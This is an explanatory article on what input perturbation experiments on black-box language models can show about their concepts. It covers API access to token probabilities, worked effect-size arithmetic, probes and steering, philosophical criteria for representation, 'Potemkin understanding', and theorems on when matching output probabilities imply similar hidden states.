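# What input perturbation experiments can and cannot establish about a black-box model's concepts

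## What is an input perturbation experiment, and what access does it need?

An input perturbation experiment changes part of a model's input and records how the output changes. For example, a researcher might cover one patch of a photograph given to an image classifier, or remove a word from a language model's prompt. Researchers use these experiments to find out what a model responds to, and often to support larger claims, such as that a language model understands negation. The experiments don't require access to the model's internals. Much research on commercial models depends on them because developers mostly keep the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, private.

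Black-box access lets someone send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but not see its weights or internal states. White-box access lets them read, and usually change, those weights and states. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) reports that recent external audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, documentation and a developer's internal test results.

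### Origins

The technique became well known through images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or just using the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, calculates the effect at each position by subtracting the class score for the masked picture from the score for the original. The size of the mask affected the map, and of six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels across, 35 pixels gave the best compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

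A grey square hides part of the picture, but the network may also detect the square itself as a new feature. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), later researchers filled the patch with random pixels instead to reduce this risk. Deleting words from a sentence raises a similar problem.

In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published LIME, which works on text and images. It switches off many random subsets of an input's parts, records the model's prediction each time, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each coefficient estimates how much one part matters near that input. In 2020, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, with Tongshuang Wu, released CheckList, a behavioral test suite for language software. Some of its tests change the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as swapping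 one place name for another, while others make a change that should push the answer in a known direction.

*The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models* (Buck, 2022), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argued for black-box investigation of large language models as a line of research in its own right. People sometimes compare the study of a network's internals to neuroscience. Buck, who was then doing such work at Redwood Research, wanted more people to try the equivalent of psychology. One suggested activity was to change a text and see how the model's predictions change, to tell where the model relies on proxies and where it makes broader sense of the text. Part of the aim was to help researchers who study internals, because they find a network easier to analyze when they already know which behavior they want to explain. One commenter expected the skill to have "major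 limitations" but to be useful alongside other techniques.

### From text to probabilities

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, but if it is misspelled, the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, may break it into several. Changing one letter can therefore replace much of what the model receives. Tokenizers differ between models and sometimes between versions of one model. For example, Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that Claude Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into more tokens than the previous version.

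The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list that it holds for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. Every layer updates the hidden states, partly by means of attention heads, components that move information from some tokens to others. After the last layer an output head converts the final token's hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

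P(token) = exp(score of that token / T) ÷ sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it increases. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

When an answer takes more than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers in group dilemmas, includes models that write 23 as "2" followed by "3". The probability of 23 is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given that "2" came first. A "2" counts as the answer 2 only if the reply ends there. Otherwise, the probability of 2 would include the probabilities of answers such as 20 and 23.

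### Kinds of black-box access

How much an experimenter can measure depends on what the developer's programming interface, or API, returns. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, distinguishes access to token probabilities from black-box access. Most experimenters call both black-box because neither reveals the model's hidden states.

The minimum access an experiment needs is sampled text. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a study of whether models can simulate a biased coin, the researchers controlled only the prompt and saw only the text of the reply. With this access, probabilities have to be estimated by counting. If the same prompt is sent m times, the share of replies that give a certain answer estimates its probability, as *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) sets out. This works tolerably for likely answers and badly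 for rare ones. If a word has a probability of one in a thousand, 200 samples will miss it about four times in five. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), which tries to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, has this problem. With a limited number of samples, many estimates fall to zero or close to it, so the method smooths them and adds a small constant before taking logarithms.

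Some APIs also return token probabilities, usually as logarithms ("logprobs"). One call can then provide an estimate that would otherwise take hundreds, and small shifts become detectable. However, these APIs return probabilities for only a few candidate tokens at each position. Early in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 returned the top five and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 returned none, according to a table in *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024). *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) puts the usual limit for commercial services at 20 or fewer. The probabilities also tend to cover only text the model generates, so an experimenter generally cannot get the probability of a particular continuation unless the model chose it or it is among the top few candidates.

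Another kind of access is prefill, which lets the experimenter write the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a page of its API documentation, gives the example of a multiple-choice question followed by a reply that already begins "The best answer is (". The model continues from there, so its next token will almost certainly be a letter. Prefill removes preambles and puts the answer where it is easy to count. It also lets the experimenter perturb the reply, for example by planting an error in the first line of a calculation to see whether the model continues from it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a cruder control, logit_bias, which lets the user add a number between −100 and 100 to a token's score before sampling. Values at the extremes can ban the token or force it.

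Access has become narrower on the leading models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Google's Gemini with the words "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box", which was an overstatement because token probabilities are also outputs. By September 2026, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) could compare them across several releases only in OpenAI's GPT family, because Gemini had dropped them at version 3.1 Pro and Claude had never had them. When J_Kvt asked on Google's forum whether their absence was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the answer was that the feature was working as intended. Access also varies within the GPT family. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported getting the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, but at one point requests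 for two or more alternatives failed on 5.2 and 5.4. Prefill is becoming less available too, and Anthropic notes that it can produce an error on Claude Haiku 5.5.

Reasoning models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, whose "thinking" mode is always on, can generate reasoning before they answer. *Flipping Against All Odds* points out that any token probability read after such reasoning is the probability of the answer *given that reasoning*. The experimenter usually wants the probability given the prompt alone, which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. Counting answers over many fresh calls estimates this average directly, so it is often the right method for these models even when token probabilities are available.

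Outside users also cannot control some parts of the system. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can identify the model behind an API, lists the tokenizer, the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) and the serving configuration among what public APIs hide. The experimenter perturbs the visible part of the input without knowing the input's full length.

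### One prompt, three changes

Suppose a model receives this prompt: *Reply with yes or no only. Is this review favourable? "I was not disappointed."* An experimenter can perturb a character by typing "disappointad", a word by deleting "not", or an instruction by dropping the first sentence. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Prompt | P(yes) | P(no) | Change in P(yes) | Change in log P(yes) − log P(no) |
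|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | | |
| One character changed | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.55 |
| "not" deleted | 0.05 | 0.93 | −0.85 | −5.34 |
| Instruction removed | 0.36 | 0.03 | −0.54 | +0.06 |

The basic effect size is a subtraction:

effect = P(answer | changed prompt) − P(answer | original prompt)

By this measure, the typo has little effect and the missing "not" has a large one. Removing the instruction also has a large effect, but in the last column "yes" is still about twelve times as likely as "no", much as before. Without the instruction, the model can answer in a full sentence, and 0.61 of the probability goes to openings such as "The" or "This", so its classification of the review may not have changed at all.

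*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* catches this by adding up the probability of all valid answers among the top five tokens. It drops any case where the total is below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution. That threshold would exclude the prompt without its instruction, which totals 0.39, but not the original prompt, which totals 0.98. The measure in the last column, which compares "yes" only with "no", comes from *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026). That study asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini whether the context supported a proposed action, removed the parts of the context that should not have counted, and recorded how far log P(yes) − log P(no) shifted. It used this measure as a substitute because its main audit needed the probability of a target token chosen by the researchers, which these models' APIs do not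 supply. "Yes" may also correspond to several tokens, for instance with and without a leading space, so *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), on protecting homework exercises from AI cheating, sums over all of them.

If the experimenter can only sample text, the share of "yes" answers takes the place of the probability. Suppose the experimenter sends each version 200 times and gets "yes" 181 times for the original and 11 times without "not". The rates are 0.905 and 0.055, so the effect is −0.85, with a 95% margin of error of about ±0.05. That margin is small enough to detect the effect of deleting "not". The typo's effect is only 0.06, with a margin of about ±0.07, so 200 calls per version are too few to detect it reliably. Narrowing that margin to ±0.02 would take about 2,150 calls per version, for one typo in one sentence. A result from a single sentence is also weak evidence about typos or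 negation in general, so a real experiment repeats the comparison over many sentences and averages the effects.

### Tools for looking inside

Li and Janson observe in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that it is hard to evaluate a model's internal logic with black-box queries. Many researchers have therefore turned to models whose weights they can access. Five of their tools are relevant to judging what a model's behavior alone can show.

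A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is present in the hidden states. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) alter a hidden state until the probe reads a different value, then run the remaining layers to see whether the model's prediction also changes.

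Activation patching means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes. A common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small model GPT-2 completes with "John". A researcher can run the model on the same sentence with other names, copy the output of one attention head into the original run, and measure how far the model's score for "John" drops. The effect is again the difference between two runs, but the change is made inside the network.

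The logit lens sends a middle layer's hidden state straight to the output head to show which token the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. Applying it layer by layer gives a rough picture of where in the network an answer forms.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's hidden states from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can name, such as French text or legal citations. They usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

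In steering, researchers change a model's hidden states while it runs, typically by adding a vector (a fixed list of numbers) that represents some feature, and observe the resulting text. If adding the "French" vector makes the model answer in French, that is evidence that the vector's direction affects the output, which a probe alone cannot provide.

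## What would it mean for a model to have a concept?

Suppose, as before, that deleting "not" from the review "I was not disappointed" cuts the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.05. A cautious researcher would report that the model responds to the word "not", while a bolder one might write that it understands negation or has a representation of it. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, even though the experiment is the same. Most claims researchers make about a model's concepts fall into one of five grades, from weakest to strongest: sensitivity, generalization, encoding, causal use and single format.

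### Five grades of claim

Here, a concept is a rule that assigns a value to each input. For example, the concept of negation assigns a statement the value "negated" or "not negated".

*Sensitivity* means that the output depends on some feature of the input. To establish it, a researcher needs inputs that differ in that feature and a difference in the output too large to attribute to sampling. The review example easily meets this standard. But the feature here is a word, and the result would look the same if the model had only learned that "not disappointed" is a common phrase in good reviews.

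*Generalization* means that the response follows the concept's value across different wordings and contexts. A model that generalizes should treat "I was never disappointed" and "At no point did it disappoint me" like the original review. It should also answer "no" to "Not only was I disappointed, I asked for a refund", which contains "not" but describes real disappointment. Tests support a claim of generalization only for the range of wordings and contexts they cover, so success with film reviews is little evidence that the model would succeed with contracts.

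*Encoding* means that a probe can read the concept's value from the model's hidden states. The amount of information they carry is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the concept's value, h is the hidden state and H is uncertainty in bits. If half the sentences are negated, H(Z) is 1 bit. A hidden state that settles the question leaves no uncertainty, so I = 1, while a useless one gives I = 0.

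Behavior provides some indirect evidence of encoding. The model computes its answers from its hidden states, so if the answers follow a concept, some hidden state must carry information about it. But it is hard to tell which concept the answers follow. In reviews that mix words like "disappointed" and "delighted", the right answer depends on both the word and whether it is negated. Perfect answers would show that the model has information about whether a review is favorable, but not that it works out negation as a separate step.

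*Causal use* means that changing the hidden state changes the output in the way the concept predicts. If a researcher altered the hidden states for "I was not disappointed" to carry the value "not negated", the probability of "yes" should fall to about 0.05, as it does when "not" is missing from the text. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) shows why the kind of change matters with a referee's example, in which a model has to continue "the man with the children". At first the model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing the information about singular and plural leaves them at 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the intervention has disturbed something else.

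Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea exact. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, such as "judge the word, then reverse the verdict if the statement is negated", and a translation from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm describes the network only if

translation(network's result after an internal change) = algorithm's result after the matching change

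for every change in an agreed set. It therefore has to predict what happens when someone interferes with the network, as well as the network's ordinary answers.

*Single format* means that the same internal state represents the concept in every context. In the simplest case, one direction in the hidden states would mark negation for "not", "never" and "without", in both film reviews and tenancy agreements, and the same probe would detect it in all of these cases. A model could lack a single format and still handle negation perfectly, using separate mechanisms for each kind of text. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that researchers should allow for several formats within one network.

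Each grade demands more than the one before, but a model can meet one without meeting all those below it. For instance, a probe might detect negation in a hidden state that has no effect on any answer. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and usability* that fields differ over what to call such a state. Many machine-learning researchers count any state that carries information as a representation, while many philosophers reserve the word for states that the system uses. Two papers can therefore both report that a model "represents negation" when one means that the model encodes negation and the other means that this encoding affects its answers. The stricter sense is more helpful here, because a state that never affects an answer can't explain the model's behavior.

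### Published criteria

The criteria philosophers have proposed mostly concern whether a model encodes the concept, whether that encoding has a causal role in what the model does, and whether the encoding has a single format. Harding proposes that a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

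Misrepresentation can explain some of a model's errors. Suppose the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its hidden state represents "waltzes" as a verb. If a researcher changes only that part of the hidden state, so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, the model should become more likely to accept the sentence. The same test would help explain why a model classifies "I was not disappointed" as a complaint. The model may have represented the statement as not negated, or it may have represented the negation correctly and made an error later, and both faults would produce the same output.

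Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a hidden state to count as a belief. They look for a state that marks statements as true or false, and set four requirements, all of them matters of degree:

- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from the state is mostly true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the values are consistent across rewordings and logically related statements. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
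- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that a model has a concept of truth. Other researchers had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using data that contained no negated statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had probably found some other property that went along with truth in the original data. The direction that marks truth can also differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which casts doubt on uniformity.

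| Grade | Closest published criteria | Can black-box experiments test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | None | Yes |
| Generalization | Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein), applied to answers instead of hidden states | Yes, over the range sampled |
| Encoding | Information (Harding); accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Only indirectly |
| Causal use | Use and misrepresentation (Harding); use (Herrmann and Levinstein) | No |
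| Single format | Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | No |

These criteria describe hidden states, so someone with black-box access can check only their counterparts in the answers, such as whether the answers are true and stay the same when the prompt is reworded. Editing the prompt can't replace editing a hidden state. Deleting "not" changes whether the statement is negated, but it also shortens the sentence and can alter every later hidden state. Harding's tests require other properties to stay approximately the same, which nobody can check without access to the hidden states.

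### Is the right behavior enough?

On dispositional and interpretive theories of mind, to have a concept is to be disposed to behave in the right ways. Decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs and desires from their choices. In radical interpretation, an approach associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, an interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true and looks for the beliefs that make best sense of what the speaker says and does. Neither approach requires each belief to correspond to an internal state. As Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, people explained one another's actions by beliefs and desires very successfully before they could examine brains. If these theories are right, a model has the concept if its answers follow negation in every context, including contexts nobody has tried. Encoding, causal use and single format then concern only how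 the model produces those answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this approach works for language models. A researcher can measure a person's confidence by offering bets, but a model can't collect winnings. They also considered models' behavior too limited to support much interpretation, and preferred to examine the models' internals, which requires white-box access. Models' behavior is much less limited now. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe systems that use search engines, work in coding environments and send e-mail.

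Friedman and Duede argue that research on models' internals has to start from behavior. A probe may find a state that marks a statement as true, fits with other such states and influences the output. This state could be a belief or what philosophers call acceptance, as when a lawyer treats a client as innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on the practical stakes. To tell them apart, a researcher has to run an input perturbation experiment, varying the evidence and the stakes to see what the model does.

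They also give an example from biology. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole fish. The researchers learned only by watching the fish catch prey that such signals are mainly used for communication, and that prey produce much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

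Friedman and Duede's argument is about method. They keep a place for probes and similar tools, and they largely set aside whether models have mental states. One can take their advice without thinking that having a concept is only a matter of behavior.

The classic argument that behavior is not enough is a 1981 thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. In it, a machine holds a conversation by looking up each input in an enormous table and returning the stored reply. If the table has a sensible reply for every possible input, the machine's behavior is faultless. It answers questions containing negation correctly, although no step in the process deals with negation. Those who think this machine understands nothing must hold that understanding depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

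Nobody could build the full table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't affect Block's argument, which is about what understanding is. But a real model can't have stored a reply to every possible prompt, so good answers to unfamiliar inputs need another explanation.

Yetman (2025) uses such answers in *Representation in large language models* to argue that models do not always work by look-up. In a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, for example, a model saw 60 pairs of color codes and color names, then had to name colors from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. The researchers also rotated the color space, which made every pairing new but preserved the relations between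 colors. The model scored 36%, which would be very hard to explain by memorized pairs.

A defender of the look-up picture can reply that the table is approximate. For example, a translation program that sorted words by their letter pairs would translate the unfamiliar word "kitty" as *chaton*, the French for "kitten", because three of the four letter pairs in "kitty" also occur in "kitten". Yetman answers that sorting inputs by shared features already involves representation. That seems right, but the features may not be the ones a researcher has in mind, since the program gets "kitty" right from its spelling alone.

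Yetman regards generalization as good evidence of representation but denies that any behavior could prove it. In Yetman's example, Maha is driving home by a memorized route when her partner asks her to collect the children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she gets home with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every possible route or taken every right turn out of habit. If she had failed, she might still have had a map but met a closed road. Yetman therefore also looks for an internal state that carries information the system can exploit and that plays a part in the mechanism behind the behavior.

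Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give an example of this further evidence. Researchers found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest levels only when the input involved the bridge. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model's output identified the model as the bridge. This shows that the feature can drive the output, but because the setting was so extreme, it is weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use.

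Beckmann and Queloz treat forming a concept like this as the most basic of three kinds of understanding. The others are connecting concepts into facts about the world and finding a principle that unifies many facts. They stress that these abilities exist alongside memorized text and shallow rules of thumb in the same model. A model might therefore answer one question about negation from memory and work out the answer to the next.

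### Potemkin understanding

Teachers use a few answers to judge whether a student understands a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people and test whether it works for models. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

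To state this formally, let an interpretation f of a concept be a function that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Correct answers to every question in the keystone rule out only the ways people misunderstand a concept. A model might misunderstand it in a way no person would and still answer them all correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with fake fronts.

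"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" used a correct definition as the keystone and tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, generating new ones and editing existing ones. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognized that they did not rhyme.

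The models failed 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is reported as 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

A definition is a doubtful keystone even for people, since a student can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in practice. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than scores from a human comparison group. They also simulated larger keystones by adding correct classifications to the definition, and found only modest gains. But they set a demanding standard of ten further correct answers, which a model that is right 95% of the time would meet only about 60% of the time.

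Another test checked models for consistency by having each one produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and OpenAI's o3-mini in fewer than 2%. The paper concludes that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That is a claim about hidden states, but the only evidence for it is the models' answers. A model with one good representation of rhyme would contradict itself in the same way if it used that representation when judging poems but not when writing them.

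The argument about keystones does not depend on the failure rates. A person who correctly interprets ten varied sentences containing "not" very probably understands negation, but a model might pass the same test by following a rule such as "answer yes if 'not' comes before a critical word". That rule gives the wrong answer for "Not only was I disappointed, I asked for a refund", and more questions like the original ten would not expose it.

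Mancoridis and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical inference still works for models. A model that correctly answers 95% of a random sample of questions should do about as well on other questions from the same source. But its score on that sample doesn't show how it will do on questions from elsewhere. To claim that a model generalizes, a researcher therefore has to decide which wordings and contexts the claim covers, and draw test sentences from all of them.

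## How much do a model's outputs determine about what is inside it?

Suppose a model's answers follow negation across a good sample of sentences. The next three grades of claim (encoding, causal use and single format) are about the model's hidden states, and how far the answers support them depends on how the model computes its outputs from those states.

### Different outputs, different hidden states

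A language model computes the probabilities for its next token from one hidden state, that of the final token after the last layer. Let h(s) be this state for the prompt s, and let F stand for the output head together with the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Then

P(next token | s) = F(h(s))

If two prompts produced the same hidden state, F would start from the same numbers both times and give the same probabilities. So when two prompts get different probabilities, their hidden states must differ. Deleting "not" from "I was not disappointed" cut the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.05, which means that it changed the hidden state. (Two different replies are not enough, because a model that samples its words can answer the same prompt in two ways.)

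A change in the output shows that something inside the model differs, but an unchanged output doesn't show that everything inside is the same. Suppose the model is asked whether a review is in English. Deleting "not" from the review leaves the answer at "yes", but the hidden states for the original review may still encode the negation, which is irrelevant to this question.

The first of these conclusions is weaker than it looks, because almost any edit changes the hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states. The proof treats the hidden state as a smooth function of the weights. For any two prompts, either all possible weights make the two states equal, or the weights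 that do so form a set so small that random weights have zero probability of falling in it. The first case is ruled out because one can always construct weights that give the two prompts different states. Training starts from random weights, which are outside the small set with probability one, and its steps don't move the weights into it.

They also looked for exceptions by comparing the final hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in several models. They counted two states as a match if they were less than a millionth apart, and found no matches. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart.

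Adding "not" to a model's input changes something inside the model, but so would adding a comma. If the output also changes, a researcher learns that the internal change affects the output, but still doesn't know whether that change has anything to do with negation.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a paper on recovering the hidden prompt behind a set of training data, extends the proof from hidden states to the full list of next-token probabilities. An experimenter who could read every probability exactly would therefore see a change after every edit. When a perturbation seems to have no effect, sampling, rounding or a short list of candidate tokens is hiding the effect. Both proofs assume exact numbers, while real computers round them, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no matches even in models whose weights they had rounded to four bits.

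### If two models gave exactly the same probabilities

If a researcher recorded every probability a model gives for every prompt, could models with different internals still fit the record? This is a question of identifiability. A hypothesis is identifiable if the data an experiment can produce would single it out from its rivals.

For the last layer, a known theorem gives a surprisingly favorable answer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state it for models of this form:

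p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) ÷ sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all tokens y′

Here f(x) is the last hidden state for the prompt x, and g(y) is the output head's list of numbers for the token y. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the token's score. Most language models fit this description.

Take two such models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), whose hidden states both have M entries. If they give the same probability to every token after every prompt, and the first model meets a "diversity condition", then

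f(x) = A f′(x) for every prompt x

where A is a single invertible matrix. The diversity condition requires the hidden states and the output head's lists to vary in all M directions. More exactly, there must be M prompts whose hidden states, measured from that of a reference prompt, are linearly independent, and M tokens whose lists are independent in the same way.

The proof is short. Choose a reference token y₀ and compare each token's log probability with it. The long sum cancels, leaving

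log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

The two models have the same probabilities, so the right-hand side is the same for both. Applying this to the M tokens in the diversity condition gives M linear equations, which are enough to calculate f(x) from f′(x). The coefficients don't depend on the prompt, so the same matrix works for every prompt.

An invertible matrix can rotate, stretch or skew the space of hidden states, but it loses no information. If a linear probe can detect negation in the last layer of one model, another linear probe can detect it in the last layer of the other. The researcher wouldn't even need the hidden states, because the differences in log probability are a linear function of f(x), so a probe trained on them could detect whatever a linear probe on the last layer could. In this ideal case, black-box access would be enough to determine whether the last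 layer linearly encodes negation.

Most of the theorem's conditions are very hard to meet, though. The models must assign exactly the same probability to every token after every possible prompt, but commercial APIs return only a few of these probabilities, if any. The models' hidden states must also have the same width. Only the diversity condition is easy to meet. It requires more tokens than dimensions, and GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

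The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, whose identifiability Nielsen and colleagues describe as an open problem. This matters for a concept like negation, which a model might compute in a middle layer. By the last layer, the hidden state might represent only that the review is favorable.

### Nearly the same probabilities

Two models trained separately almost never match exactly, so the practical question is whether nearly equal probabilities mean nearly equivalent hidden states. Nielsen and colleagues proved that they need not, at least if "nearly equal" has its usual meaning of a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

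KL = average over prompts of: sum over y of p(y | x) × log [p(y | x) ÷ p′(y | x)]

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The proof constructs pairs of models that output almost the same probabilities but have very different hidden states. For example, an image classifier's last hidden state might have two entries, so that each picture is a point on a plane. The output head has one arrow for each label, and the arrows point outward like the spokes of a wheel. Pictures with the same label, such as trucks or ships, cluster near that label's arrow. In the second model, the arrows are shuffled into a different order, and each cluster of pictures moves with its arrow.

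Each picture is still as close to its own arrow as before, so the right label still gets most of the probability. Only the neighbors have changed, so a truck's small leftover probability might go mainly to "automobile" in the first model and to "horse" in the second. Making all the arrows longer shrinks the leftover probability towards zero and reduces the KL divergence, but doesn't move the pictures. For some shuffles, no matrix can turn one arrangement into the other.

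In a simulation of this kind, lengthening the arrows from 3 to 18 units reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when one set of hidden states is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, showed a similar difference. In one training run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another they lay between the automobiles and the horses. The runs had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal even though they performed about equally well. This weakens the result as support for the theorem. In another experiment, on artificial data, wider networks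 learned more similar hidden states, so large models may resemble one another more than they would in the worst case.

KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so it almost ignores unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues proposed a different measure, the log-likelihood variance distance, which counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. Roughly, it takes the difference between the two models' log probabilities, after rescaling, and measures how much this difference varies across prompts and tokens. If the distance is at most ε, then a measure of how far the two models' last layers are from equivalent is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in a hidden state. This guarantee is loose. With 4,096 entries, it rules nothing out unless ε is below about 0.0001.

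A year later, much the same team found a simpler measure. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used the typical gap between the two models' logits:

d² = average over prompts of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where u(x) is the full list of scores for a prompt, shifted so that their average is zero. A small enough d guarantees similar last layers. A small KL divergence can guarantee a small d, but only if every token's probability is at least some τ, and even then d² can be as large as the divergence multiplied by 4(log τ)² ÷ τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

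They also showed how this can affect a concept. They trained a teacher classifier on pictures of birds to predict both the class of each bird and an attribute such as the color of its crest. They then trained students to copy only the teacher's class probabilities, using different measures of the distance between the students' probabilities and the teacher's.

| | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute |
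|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Students trained on two versions of logit distance | 0.92 | 0.75 and 0.72 |

Guessing the attribute would score 0.03. The student trained on KL divergence was slightly better than its teacher at naming birds, but a linear probe found almost no trace of the attribute in its last layer. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the other students were closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. The experiment also used image classifiers with small last layers, and the team has not yet repeated it on language models. But a researcher who compared only the labels would have had no reason to suspect that the attribute was missing.

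### What token probabilities add to text

A sampled answer shows which token won. Token probabilities also show how the losing tokens compared, and the theorem depends on exactly this information.

A model's outputs can reveal the width of its last hidden layer. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a last hidden state with 1,024 entries. Every list of 50,000 scores then depends on only 1,024 numbers. If a researcher collects the lists for 2,000 prompts and stacks them as rows in a table, at most 1,024 of the rows can be linearly independent. The researcher can therefore find the width from the number of independent rows, called the rank of the table.

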